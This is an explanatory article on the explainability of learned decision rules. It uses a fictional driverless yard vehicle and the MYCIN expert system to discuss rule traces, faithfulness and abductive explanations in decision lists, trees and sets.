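# Explainability of learned decision rules in safety-relevant AI

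## Learned decision rules and the questions asked about them

A decision rule is a statement of the form "if these conditions hold, give this output". Some AI systems decide by applying a collection of such rules. In many of these systems the rules are learned, meaning that an algorithm chose them using records of past cases. Learned decision rules appeal to people who must answer for a system's behaviour, because a person can read the rules and the system can report which one produced a given output. A large neural network computes its output from millions of numerical weights and has no such rule for a person to read.

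Explainability is the study of how people can find out why an AI system produced a particular output. Researchers often treat rule-based models as easy to explain, and some recommend them for safety-critical work for that reason. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) argue in *No silver bullet* that someone who reads an explanation directly from such a model will often include conditions that the decision did not need, so even these models need explaining. Much of the dispute depends on what the person asking "why?" wants to know.

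### Lists, trees and sets

Take a small driverless tractor that moves trailers around a freight yard. The vehicle and its rules are fictional, but assume that an algorithm learned the rules from logged driving. The vehicle works from five yes-or-no readings: whether a sensor has a fault, whether an obstacle stands in its path, whether the range finder shows a short distance ("near"), whether it is moving fast, and whether the ground is wet. Its rules are these:

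- Rule 1: if sensor fault, stop.
- Rule 2: else if obstacle and near, stop.
- Rule 3: else if fast and wet, slow.
- Default: go.

This is a decision list, a set of rules in a fixed order. The vehicle starts at the top and takes the output of the first rule whose conditions all hold. That rule "fires", and the rules below it are not used. The last line is the default rule, which has no conditions and supplies the output when no other rule applies. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) introduced the form and suggested reading it as a general pattern with the exceptions placed first. Read this way, the yard vehicle goes unless it is moving fast on wet ground, is near an obstacle, or has a broken sensor.

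Suppose the readings show no sensor fault, an obstacle, a short distance, high speed and wet ground. Rule 1 does not fire because it requires a sensor fault. Rule 2 requires an obstacle and a short distance. Both conditions hold, so rule 2 fires and the vehicle stops. The vehicle does not check rule 3, even though it is moving fast on wet ground.

A decision tree arranges the tests as branches instead. Each fork tests one input, the result picks the branch, and the output sits at the end of the path. Each set of inputs follows only one path, so exactly one rule fires if one reads each path as a rule, as *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) points out. A tree that behaves like the yard list could test for the fault first, then the obstacle, then the distance. It would then have to test speed and wetness in two separate places, once for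 no obstacle and once for a distant one, and would end in eight outputs where the list has three rules and a default.

Decision lists and decision trees can be converted into each other. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (2015) describes a list as a one-sided tree and notes that any tree can become a list. A learning algorithm in *Falling Trees* (2026) penalizes each branching, and the trees it returns get closer to plain lists as the penalty increases.

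The rules in a decision set have no order. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) defines the output by how many rules an input satisfies. If it satisfies exactly one, it gets that rule's output; if none, it gets the default; and if several, a tie-breaking procedure decides. Without the word "else" in the yard list, the input above satisfies both rule 2 and rule 3. One rule's output is to stop and the other's is only to slow down, a conflict known as negative overlap.

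Lakkaraju and her co-authors still prefer sets because each rule can stand by itself, whereas a later rule in a list also depends on the rules before it. In their example list for medical diagnosis, the third rule assigns diabetes to patients over a certain age and body-mass index, but only if neither the lung-cancer rule nor the depression rule applied to them first. The drawback of sets is that their rules alone do not settle every case. In the same experiments, the default or the tie-break settled between 14% and 22% of cases.

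### Learning rules from examples

An algorithm that learns rules starts from a table of past cases. For the yard vehicle, each row would hold the five readings at one logged moment and what the driver did. A common greedy method finds one rule that fits many rows well, removes the rows that rule matches, and searches the remaining rows for the next rule. In *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, Segal and Etzioni (1994) point out that the algorithm learns each rule in isolation, but the rules can only be evaluated together, because the accuracy of the list depends on how they overlap.

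Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, search for the best whole list. Their algorithm minimises

R = ℓ + λK,

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is a small constant that acts as a price per rule. The price is there because extra rules and conditions let a model fit more specific patterns, which usually raises accuracy, as *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025) observes, and makes the model harder to read. With λ = 0.01, one more rule costs as much as getting another 1% of the cases wrong. Say the yard log has 10,000 moments and the three-rule list gets 400 of them wrong. Its score is 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, and a fourth rule is worth having only if it removes more than 100 errors.

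The algorithm builds lists from the top down. Later rules cannot undo the mistakes of the opening rules, so once those mistakes plus the penalty for the rules reach the score of the best complete list so far, the algorithm discards every list that begins that way. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list made from its candidate rules scores better on the training data. One list it found, for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, has three rules and a default, like the yard list.

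Angelino and her co-authors prove that every rule in an optimal list must capture at least a fraction λ of the training cases, where λ is the penalty for each rule. At λ = 0.01, a hazard that appears in fewer than one in a hundred logged moments cannot have its own rule, however deadly it is. Rule 1 could stay in the yard list only if at least 100 of the 10,000 rows recorded sensor faults, or if the engineers had set a lower penalty. The score also counts a needless stop and a collision equally, as one mistake each.

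### Who asks, where people can get hurt

A setting is safety-relevant when a wrong decision can injure someone. For example, a yard vehicle that fails to stop can crush a foot. A wrongly refused loan may be serious, but it does not cause this kind of harm. People in several roles will want explanations from the vehicle. For public roads, the survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) lists passengers, pedestrians, developers, mechanics, auditors, regulators, insurers and accident investigators.

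Developers ask for explanations so that they can fix the system. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes engineers reviewing a system's responses, especially to rare situations, and then refining the system. A safety assessor instead has to judge whether the vehicle may operate at all. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), explanations can give a certifying authority confidence in a system, and the kind of explanation the authority needs depends on how a failure would affect safety and whether the system can hand control back to an operator. The white paper also warns that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is itself correct were still lacking.

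The operator has the least time. On a road or in a yard, the operator may be working remotely, and *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) counts remote operators among the people outside the vehicle who have a stake in it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) cautions that too much detail can delay an operator's decision at a critical moment. Showing the operator the full set of rules, which an assessor would welcome, could therefore be hazardous.

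An accident investigator works backwards from the damage. *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a crash between a self-driving car and a human-driven one at a four-way intersection without signals. The investigators examine each car's decisive action at one time step to establish which of them acted wrongly, and this determines who is financially responsible. The affected person might be a yard worker who had to jump clear of the vehicle. She never chose to deal with it and may have no access to its logs.

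### Five questions in one

Any of these people might ask, "Why did it do that?" They could mean at least five different questions, which are as follows for the input above (no sensor fault, obstacle, near, fast, wet).

1. Which rule fired? Rule 2.
2. Which conditions were enough for the decision? The obstacle and the short distance. With those two in place the vehicle stops at any speed and on any surface, and it would stop with a sensor fault too, under rule 1. Logicians call a smallest sufficient set of this kind an abductive explanation.
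3. Which conditions would have changed the outcome? Take away the obstacle, or put it further off, and the vehicle slows instead of stopping, because rule 3 now fires. Drying the ground alone would have made no difference.
4. Why should anyone believe the rule? So far the only reason on offer is that it fitted the logged driving.
5. Are these rules what acted? That depends on how the vehicle is wired, and nothing in the list can settle it.

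Marques-Silva and Ignatiev distinguish sufficient conditions, which answer "why?", from outcome-changing conditions, which answer "why not something else?". Both are facts about the model, as is the identity of the rule that fired, and someone with the list and the readings can work out all three. The three are still different. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) shows on small lists that the rule that fires can include conditions the decision did not depend on. An operator who wants the vehicle moving again needs to know what would change the outcome, and the rule's number may be of little use to her.

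Whether to believe the rule depends on facts about the yard, namely the braking distances, how reliable the range finder is, and whether the logged drivers drove well. A good accuracy score is not enough. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They conclude that accuracy alone cannot justify choosing one of them. Another algorithm run on the same yard log might have returned a list that scored just as well but stops for obstacles only when the vehicle is moving fast. A vehicle using that list would roll slowly into a person, so the assessor has to know which list is in the vehicle.

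The last question is whether the list controlled the vehicle. A separate emergency brake may have stopped the vehicle before the list produced any output. Or a neural network may drive the vehicle, and engineers may have fitted the list afterwards to imitate it, in which case fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree, becomes important. An investigator would do well to begin with this question, because if something else applied the brakes, the first three answers may all be correct about the list and still not explain the accident.

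### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly states what produced the decision in the system that made it, and plausible if people find it convincing. The distinction in this form comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who argue that an explanation can have either property without the other. If a loose cable triggers rule 1 while a pallet happens to lie in the vehicle's way, "it stopped for the pallet" is plausible but unfaithful. The faithful explanation is "it stopped for a sensor fault", which a driver who sees a pallet and no fault would find implausible.

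Anyone who mistakenly accepts the pallet story will leave the cable loose. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who takes the explanation of a reoffending score to be the model's real reasoning. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) says more generally that such an explanation can deceive users about how the model behaves.

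An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment about a tool that highlights parts of a text to explain a model's answer. The tool highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers that come with sensible-looking highlights and perform better as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Studies with users can therefore measure whether an explanation is plausible and useful, but not whether it is faithful.

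Jacovi and Goldberg also do not exempt models that their designers call inherently interpretable, because they consider that label a claim that someone has to verify. Verification is hard for opaque models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which defines faithfulness in much the same way, notes that nobody can directly observe how a language model reaches a decision, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose results can vary from task to task. Verification is easier for a rule list if the list is the program that runs, because an engineer can then compare the explanation with a record of what the program executed.

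## What a rule trace records and what it leaves out

A trace is the record of the tests a program made and the rules that fired in reaching one decision. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University ran an early and unusually thorough test of the idea that a trace explains a decision. Their program, MYCIN, advised doctors on which organism was causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its builders worked with physicians for about four years and wrote its roughly 450 rules by hand, rather than having an algorithm learn them.

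A doctor who follows a program's advice remains responsible for the patient, so the group developing MYCIN wanted it to show its reasoning. The project's own history of this work, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces it to a debugging command that Edward Shortliffe, one of the developers, had written to display the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the group realised that displaying the same rule in English would partly justify MYCIN's questions to a doctor. Randall Davis, another developer, later turned the command into WHY and added a companion, HOW.

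### WHY and HOW

Unlike the yard vehicle, which runs down its list from readings to output, MYCIN works backwards from a goal, such as finding out which organism is causing a patient's meningitis. It tries every rule that could conclude something about that goal, and each condition in those rules becomes a further goal. If the rules cannot settle a condition, MYCIN asks the doctor. Every conclusion has a certainty factor, a number that is 1 when the conclusion is definite.

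William Clancey joined the project in 1975 as a doctoral student. Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reproduces a consultation about a patient named J. Smith, in which three rules matter:

- Rule 343: if the patient is not a compromised host, then the patient is not immunosuppressed (1.0).
- Rule 395: if the patient is not immunosuppressed, then the patient has not received corticosteroids (1.0).
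- Rule 543: if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial and the patient is receiving corticosteroids, then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

A compromised host is a patient whose defences against infection are down. Corticosteroids are drugs that can weaken those defences.

MYCIN's twenty-third question is whether J. Smith is a compromised host. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints rule 343, which uses the answer to help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up rule 395, which uses immunosuppression to help determine whether the patient has received corticosteroids. A third brings up rule 543, with the three conditions already established, the one still open, and the goal of finding the organism. The doctor then answers no to the original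 question. The patient is not immunosuppressed under rule 343 and has had no corticosteroids under rule 395, so rule 543 fails on its fourth condition.

MYCIN treated "why" only as a question about which rule needed a fact and which goal that rule served. Davis knew that a doctor might mean something else. According to Clancey, he pointed out that the program couldn't answer other readings of the question because it lacked knowledge of the reasons behind the rules and the plan behind their use.

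HOW works in the other direction, showing where a fact came from. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues give an example in which the doctor asks MYCIN how it knew that an organism could grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN cites rule 027, with a certainty of 0.8. When asked how it knew the result of a laboratory stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered with that result.

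The WHY and HOW commands both read from a structure that the developers called the history tree. Each node represents a goal and records whether the program asked the user or tried rules, which rules succeeded, and why the others failed. When a rule's condition sets up a new goal, the program places that goal below the rule. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down it. Because the tree also records failures, a doctor can ask why the program did not reach a conclusion. In one session, a user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus. The program's answer was that only rule 033 could have identified streptococcus, but the rule requires a round organism and this one was definitely a rod.

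### What students could not learn from the rules

Clancey built a tutoring program, GUIDON, to teach medical students using the same rules. GUIDON describes a patient in general terms. The student, acting as the consultant, asks for further facts and proposes a diagnosis, and GUIDON compares the student's questions and conclusions with MYCIN's on the same case.

Teaching is a harder test of an explanation than consultation. A practising doctor may already know most of the rules and need only a reminder, but a student has to learn why a rule holds and when to think of it. Clancey concluded in *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* that the rules were a good foundation for a tutor but not sufficient by themselves. The number of rules was also a problem, since in a typical case about 90 of them, roughly a fifth, contributed to the conclusions and hundreds more failed.

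In the 1981 report he admits he was completely surprised by how little the explanation facility could help a student. He sorts the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategy is the plan for what to consider first. Structure is the way the subject divides into classes, such as common and unusual causes of a disease. Support is the reason a rule is correct. The people who wrote the rules had drawn on all three, but MYCIN had no record of them.

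Much of the order in which MYCIN asks its questions has no strategy behind it. In one consultation it asks about past surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infections caught in hospital and burns, among other things. MYCIN gathers the rules that bear on a goal and tries them in numerical order. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the numbers reflect only the order in which people typed the rules in. If a student asks why the program considered alcoholism before steroids, the correct answer is that the alcoholism rule is number 535 and the steroids rule is number 543.

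The order of the rules changes the output in the yard list, but in MYCIN it mostly affects the order of the questions, because MYCIN tries all the rules for a goal.

The rule writers often did plan the order of the conditions inside a rule. Under rule 535, two particular organisms may be the cause if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. About 40 rules open with the same first three conditions. These make the program establish that there is meningitis, and then that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria, which is roughly how a physician narrows down a diagnosis. The age condition keeps the program from asking whether a small child drinks, so only the alcoholism condition is evidence about the cause.

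A trace of rule 535 shows that five conditions held, but it doesn't distinguish the one that is evidence for the disease from the four that control the conversation. A reader could easily conclude that being over 17 is a risk factor for this kind of meningitis.

MYCIN also lacked structural knowledge, such as a statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The steroids rule groups three organisms because they are all rod-shaped bacteria of a kind that normally lives in the body and can cause infection when its defences are down, but the rule lists only their names. Another rule infers the same three organisms from a low white blood cell count. A physician would see that both rules rest on the same reasoning about a weakened patient, but MYCIN could not point this out because its rules did not represent the shared idea.

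### The tetracycline rule

Support is the knowledge that matters most for safety because it explains why anyone should believe a rule. Clancey's standard example is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients less than 8 years old. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls writing an essay in April 1975 about why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what every word meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

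WHY would have been no help to him. It would have told him that the rule needs the patient's age and serves the goal of choosing a drug. The 1981 report fills in the steps between the child and the prohibition:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
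5. So the doctor should not give the drug.

The second and third steps are biological. The fourth is a judgement that people mind having blackened permanent teeth, for social reasons. The rule contains neither the biology nor the social judgement.

A doctor who knows the reasons behind the rule against giving tetracycline to young children also knows when to break it. If the infection might kill the child and tetracycline will not, stained teeth may be acceptable. Without those reasons, a doctor cannot tell whether the rule is meant to prevent death or discoloration, and will probably follow it in both cases.

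Clancey gives a second case of this sort. Doctors associated *Coccidioides*, an organism that can cause meningitis, with California's San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds once carried it to the San Francisco Bay Area and people there developed meningitis. A physician who understands that the patient must come into contact with the organism can make sense of a case in someone who never visited the valley, while rules written for the usual pattern are no help.

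The five steps could easily become fifty if we added details such as which ions are involved and under what conditions they bind. Clancey notes that the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds, and that nobody wants all of it. People are satisfied when an explanation reaches something they already accept, such as the fact that patients don't want black teeth.

That point depends on the listener. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built a prototype in which users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. At level 3, the program explains that overactive parathyroid glands raise the calcium in the blood, which causes kidney stones. At level 7, it also describes bone cell activity. They also give an example of a MYCIN rule that, like the tetracycline rule, omits its reason. The rule recommends carbenicillin with a second antibiotic for serious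 *Pseudomonas* infections, but doesn't state that this is because the two drugs reinforce each other.

Not every rule needs a chain of causes. Clancey found four kinds of justification among MYCIN's rules:

- Identification: the rule uses the known properties of a class. An organism with a certain stain and shape that grows without oxygen may belong to the genus *Bacteroides*.
- Cause: the rule links a cause and its effect, as the tetracycline and steroids rules do.
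- World fact: the rule rests on common knowledge. A male patient is not pregnant.
- Definition: the rule follows from what a term means. If a patient took a drug by mouth and the gut absorbs it poorly, the patient did not receive an adequate dose.

He thinks it is enough to name the fact or definition behind a rule, unless the rule is causal. Causal rules need more. Researchers have a good model of the process behind some of them, but for others they know only which thing causes which, or only that two things go together. All of these rules have the same if-then form.

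Clancey explains that the certainty factors in the causal rules combine judgements of probability with judgements of costs and benefits, including how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing a treatment. So the 0.4 for *E. coli* in the steroids rule does not mean that 40% of patients who fit the rule have it. Checking the figure against hospital records would test only part of what the rule's author meant by it.

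### True rules, false reasons

A rule trace could include a justification for each rule, but a justification can be false even when the rule works. Clancey gives the example of a rule that a low level of glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis, rather than the viral or fungal kind. Medical students had long learned this by thinking of "bacteria eating glucose", but Clancey reports that biological research had discredited this explanation. He still calls it a useful mnemonic, because students who believe it remember the rule and apply it correctly.

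This failure differs from the unfaithful explanations that worried Jacovi and Goldberg. A program that applied the glucose rule and printed the story beside it could report its own steps entirely faithfully while making a false statement about bacteria. Checking the program's log would not reveal the error, and neither would checking the program's accuracy on past patients, since the rule gives the right answers.

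Experts cannot always give the true reason for a rule. When the MYCIN group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not say why the rules were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they plainly had not consciously reasoned that way before. Clancey's explanation is that the steps between a rule's premises and its conclusion stay the same from patient to patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. The justification for an expert's rule is therefore often a reconstruction, even when the expert provides it.

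By 1993 Clancey preferred to call this support knowledge a design rationale, meaning an account of why people built the model as they did, which helps them to improve it. He and his colleagues had earlier thought of it as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. People can find rationalizations for and against a rule as circumstances change. Clancey thought a good rationale should cite how the earlier version fell short in actual use.

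On this view, the tetracycline chain is still worth having, because whoever maintains the rules can use it to see what to reconsider if, say, a chemist makes a version of the drug that does not bind to bone. But writing the chain down does not make the rule correct. Clinical evidence is needed to show whether tetracycline stains children's teeth, and a well-written rationale can be as wrong as the glucose story.

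### What a trace is good for

A defender of traces can accept all of this and reply that traces were never meant for this purpose. The project's history lists five reasons for having a system explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. GUIDON tested traces for education, where they are weak. The original command was for debugging, where traces have three advantages that few other explanations have.

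A rule trace records every step the program took. The history tree contains the goals the program pursued, the rules it tried and the answers the doctor typed, including both failures and successes. A single answer gives only part of this record. Wallis and Shortliffe note that MYCIN's replies accurately describe a portion of its reasoning, and that a user who wants the overall picture has to ask for all the rules involved. The complete record also contains clutter, including conditions the decision did not need.

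The trace is also likely to be faithful, because the explanation facility reads the same rules that MYCIN runs. These rules are built from about 60 basic functions, each with a template for turning it into English. The facility fills in the templates from the current rule, so an explanation cannot cite an outdated version. Its account of how MYCIN uses the rules is less dependable. Scott and colleagues say they did not try to make the facility read the code that applies the rules. Programmers instead built that knowledge into the routines that answer questions. If someone had changed how MYCIN selects rules without updating those routines, the explanations would have continued to describe the old method.

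A second advantage is that engineers can replay a trace. Given the same rules and the same answers from the doctor, the program repeats the same steps, and an engineer can change one answer and see what follows. To replay the yard vehicle's decision, an investigator needs only the five readings and the list that was in use. A human driver can describe why he braked, but an investigator can't rerun his decision to see whether he would have braked on a drier road.

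Lastly, a trace helps people find faults. Suppose J. Smith had been taking steroids. The final advice would show only that MYCIN had not considered the three organisms on the basis of steroid use, but the tree shows where the mistake came in. Rule 543 failed on its steroid condition. The finding for that condition came from rule 395, which relied on rule 343, which relied on the answer to question 23. The doctor had answered that the patient was not a compromised host, perhaps without thinking about steroids, and the program inferred that the patient was not taking any. A builder might then decide that MYCIN should ask about steroids directly.

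The same method works in the yard. Suppose the vehicle drives into a pallet, and the trace shows that rule 1 did not fire because there was no sensor fault, rule 2 because "near" was false, and rule 3 because the ground was dry, so the list gave its default output, "go". Investigators can go straight to the range finder. If it reported four metres when the pallet was one metre away, they have found a faulty input. If the trace had instead shown that rule 2 fired, the list's output would have been correct, and they would check the brakes.

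A third possibility is that the range finder measured the distance correctly, but the distance was just too long to count as "near". In that case, every component worked as intended, and the vehicle still hit the pallet. The trace leads the investigators to the threshold for "near" but doesn't show whether it is too short. To determine that, they need to know the vehicle's stopping distance.

### When nobody wrote the rule

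People who reached that point with MYCIN could at least ask those who had written the rules. Clancey later rebuilt the system as NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately from the medical rules. Doing so took many hours of consultation with the original authors to work out what they had written. They could explain that a condition was there to prevent a silly question, or that an expert had insisted on it. Looking back in 1993, Clancey thought that his old printout of the rules, labelled "What Mycin Knows", should have carried the names of the doctors whose knowledge it represented.

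A learned rule has no author who can explain why it was written. The engineers can explain why they chose the readings, the past cases and the learning algorithm. If they kept the data and settings, they can also show that the algorithm selected a rule because it improved the score of the whole list of rules on the training cases. This is a complete and faithful explanation of the algorithm's choice, but it doesn't explain why a vehicle should slow down on wet ground.

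The difference matters most when a condition looks odd. When Clancey found an age limit in a rule about meningitis, he could assume that someone had included it for a reason. An odd condition in a learned rule may reflect a real hazard that nobody had noticed, a habit of the drivers in the log, or a coincidence in the data. Interviews can't determine which, because no person chose the condition.

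Engineers can often easily write a justification for a rule, but the trace doesn't show whether it is correct. If the yard vehicle slows when it is moving fast on wet ground, they might say that water lengthens the braking distance. If the vehicle also had a clock and the algorithm returned "if fast and afternoon, slow", they could say that low sun dazzles the sensors. That might be true, or the afternoon shift might have employed more cautious drivers. The trace would look the same in both cases, so the engineers would have to test the sensors in the yard at different times of day.

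## Conditions that were enough for the decision

Tests in the yard can show whether low sun dazzles the sensors, but they aren't needed to find out which conditions were enough to make the vehicle slow down. Those conditions can be worked out logically from the vehicle's rules and the readings, and they often differ from the conditions of the rule that fired.

### Sufficient sets

A set of readings is sufficient for a decision if the system would decide the same way whenever those readings had the same values, whatever the other readings were. Write v for the input that the system received, κ for the function that turns an input into an output, and S for a set of readings. Then S is sufficient if

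for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A set S of readings is sufficient for a decision if every possible input that matches the actual one on those readings gets the same output. The full set of readings is always sufficient. An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one reading is removed. It is "smallest" only in this sense, so one decision can have an abductive explanation with two readings and another with three. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev interpret each abductive explanation as a rule about the model that has no exceptions.

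In the yard list, rule 1 stops the vehicle if there is a sensor fault, and rule 2 stops it if there is an obstacle at a short distance. Rule 3 slows it if it is moving fast on wet ground. Otherwise it goes. Suppose the readings show no fault and no obstacle, but a short distance, perhaps because the range finder has picked up a wall beside the lane. If they also show that the vehicle is moving fast on wet ground, rule 3 applies and the vehicle slows.

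The vehicle was moving fast on wet ground when it slowed, but those two conditions are not enough for that decision. With both fixed, the other three readings can vary to give eight possible inputs. The vehicle stops in the four that have a sensor fault and in the one that has no fault but has an obstacle at a short distance. It slows in only the remaining three.

One way to find an abductive explanation is to start with all five readings fixed and try to free them one at a time. Freeing the distance does not change the decision, because rule 2 cannot fire without an obstacle. Freeing the fault reading could make the vehicle stop under rule 1, so "no fault" has to stay fixed. "No obstacle" has to stay fixed too, since the distance is now free and an obstacle might be near. "Fast" and "wet" also have to stay fixed, because the vehicle might go if either were freed. The explanation is no fault,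 no obstacle, fast and wet, and rule 3 includes only two of these four conditions. One pass over the readings is enough, because freeing more readings only adds inputs to check, so a reading that had to stay fixed earlier still has to stay fixed later.

If one reading changes to show an obstacle, the obstacle and the short distance are enough to stop the vehicle. The trace also includes "no fault", which is redundant because a fault would also have stopped the vehicle.

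An explanation with too few conditions is more dangerous than one with too many. Suppose the engineers put a new rule, "if manual override, go", at the top of the list. A worker who hears that the vehicle stopped "because an obstacle was near" may trust it to stop for her the next time, but it will not stop if someone has switched on the override.

For lists, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe a method that a person can follow by hand. The person takes the conditions of the rule that fired and, for each earlier rule with a different output, adds the first of its conditions that failed. The resulting conditions are always enough for the decision, and in the slowing case they are exactly the four conditions above.

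The recipe can still include unnecessary conditions, because a later rule may give the same output when the fired rule doesn't apply. If the yard list also had a rule 4, "else if fast, slow", then wetness would not matter, since rule 4 would slow the vehicle on dry ground. To remove redundant conditions, a person therefore has to consider rules the vehicle never reached.

### Redundancy in decision trees

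The conditions along a path through a decision tree are always sufficient for the decision, because every input that meets them reaches the same output. However, the path may be much longer than necessary.

A decision tree for the yard vehicle could test for the fault first, then for an obstacle, then for the distance if there is an obstacle, and finally for speed and wetness where they matter. Four of its eight paths then contain a redundant condition. In the path "no fault, obstacle, near", the fault reading is irrelevant. The three paths for a distant obstacle all include "obstacle", which is redundant because the long distance already rules out a stop under rule 2.

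A simple function shows how bad this can get. Its output is 1 if at least one of n yes-or-no inputs x₁, …, xₙ is 1. Suppose a tree computes this function and never tests the same input twice on one path.

1. Follow the path for the case in which every input is 0. The output is 0, and the path must test all n inputs. If it skipped one, that input could change to 1 without changing the path, and the tree would wrongly output 0 again.
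2. Go back to the last test on this path, say the test of xⱼ, and take the other branch. This second path also tests all n inputs. It finds xⱼ = 1 and every other input 0, so the output is 1.
3. The condition xⱼ = 1 settles the output by itself. The other n − 1 conditions on the path are redundant.

*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) uses the function "x₁ or x₂" to show that a path in a decision tree can have more conditions than are needed for the decision. It then proves a similar result for a function built from pairs of inputs, where a path can have n conditions although two are enough. The proof covers every tree for this function, so a better learning algorithm would not help.

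These functions might be rare in practice, so the researchers also trained trees on 80 public data sets. They used two programs: Interpretable AI, which they limited to a depth of six, and ITI, which tends to grow deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained at least one redundant condition. Trees for recognising letters had almost no redundancy, while seven of the eight paths in one ITI tree had redundant conditions. Those seven paths covered 98% of all possible inputs, but many possible inputs may never occur, so the share of real cases could be different.

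Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured redundancy on the cases in the data sets instead. In many data sets, some decisions had paths with no redundant conditions. But in the worst data set for Interpretable AI, about 60% of the conditions in an average explanation were redundant. For decision lists learned with the CN2 algorithm and explained with a version of the hand recipe, the worst average was about 50%.

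They also looked at a published decision tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, whose longest paths have 19 tests. On one of those paths, at least 10 of the 19 conditions were redundant. They found this by hand because they could not obtain the tree in machine-readable form. So experts can sometimes find redundancy by inspection, although "at least 10" suggests that they could not be sure of finding all of it.

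In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) report paths with unnecessary conditions even in trees that are provably optimal in size or accuracy, and in example trees from textbooks. They prove that only a very restricted class of functions has trees without any redundancy. In medicine, they worry that an unnecessary condition could draw a physician's attention away from the symptoms that matter for the diagnosis.

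### Computing an explanation

For a tree, a computer can find one abductive explanation quickly. The method uses the fact that a set of conditions is sufficient exactly when it contradicts every path that leads to a different output. In the yard tree, every path that does not end in "stop" includes either "no obstacle" or "not near". Together, the conditions "obstacle" and "near" contradict all of these paths, so no other condition is needed.

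The algorithm in Izza and colleagues' 2020 paper starts with the conditions on the path that the input followed. It drops them one at a time, each time checking whether the remaining conditions still contradict every path that leads to a different decision. If they don't, it restores the dropped condition. For one path, the work grows at most with the square of the number of nodes in the tree. In the paper's experiments, removing redundant conditions took less than half a second for every Interpretable AI tree and 5.4 seconds for the slowest ITI tree.

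Finding conditions that were enough for a decision is harder with decision lists, because a rule applies only if every earlier rule fails, and each earlier rule can fail in several ways. For example, a decision list can encode a logic puzzle with many requirements, such as "A or B must be true" and "B must be false or C must be true". Each requirement becomes a rule that outputs "stop" when the requirement is broken, and the default is "go". The list outputs "go" only for an input that meets all the requirements, so checking whether a decision to stop depended on any of the input values requires checking whether the puzzle has a solution.

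This kind of puzzle is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. No known method solves every large case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a more elaborate list of the same sort to prove that deciding whether a list's output can change at all is as hard as SAT. They had shown in 2021 that finding one abductive explanation for a list is also hard in this sense.

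Hard problems of this kind can still be easy to solve in most cases that arise. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that satisfy a logical formula or proves that none exist. To check whether "fast and wet" is sufficient for slowing, an engineer uses the solver to look for an input that is fast and wet but does not make the vehicle slow down. The solver might return a counterexample, such as an input with a sensor fault. If the engineer adds "no fault" and "no obstacle" and repeats the search, the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

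An engineer can find an abductive explanation by repeating this check once for each reading. In the experiments with trees and CN2 lists, the checks took a small fraction of a second per decision. A computer can therefore explain lists of this size despite the hardness result, but that result makes it unreasonable to expect an operator to do the same work in her head.

### When the fired rule is itself the explanation

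Most users would prefer a model whose fired rule they could read as the explanation. Siala and colleagues worked out when this is possible for a decision set, whose rules have no order. Their result has two parts:

- If the fired rule cannot apply together with any rule that has a different output, its conditions are sufficient.
- If the set has no negative overlap anywhere, and none of its rules or conditions is redundant, the fired rule's conditions are an abductive explanation.

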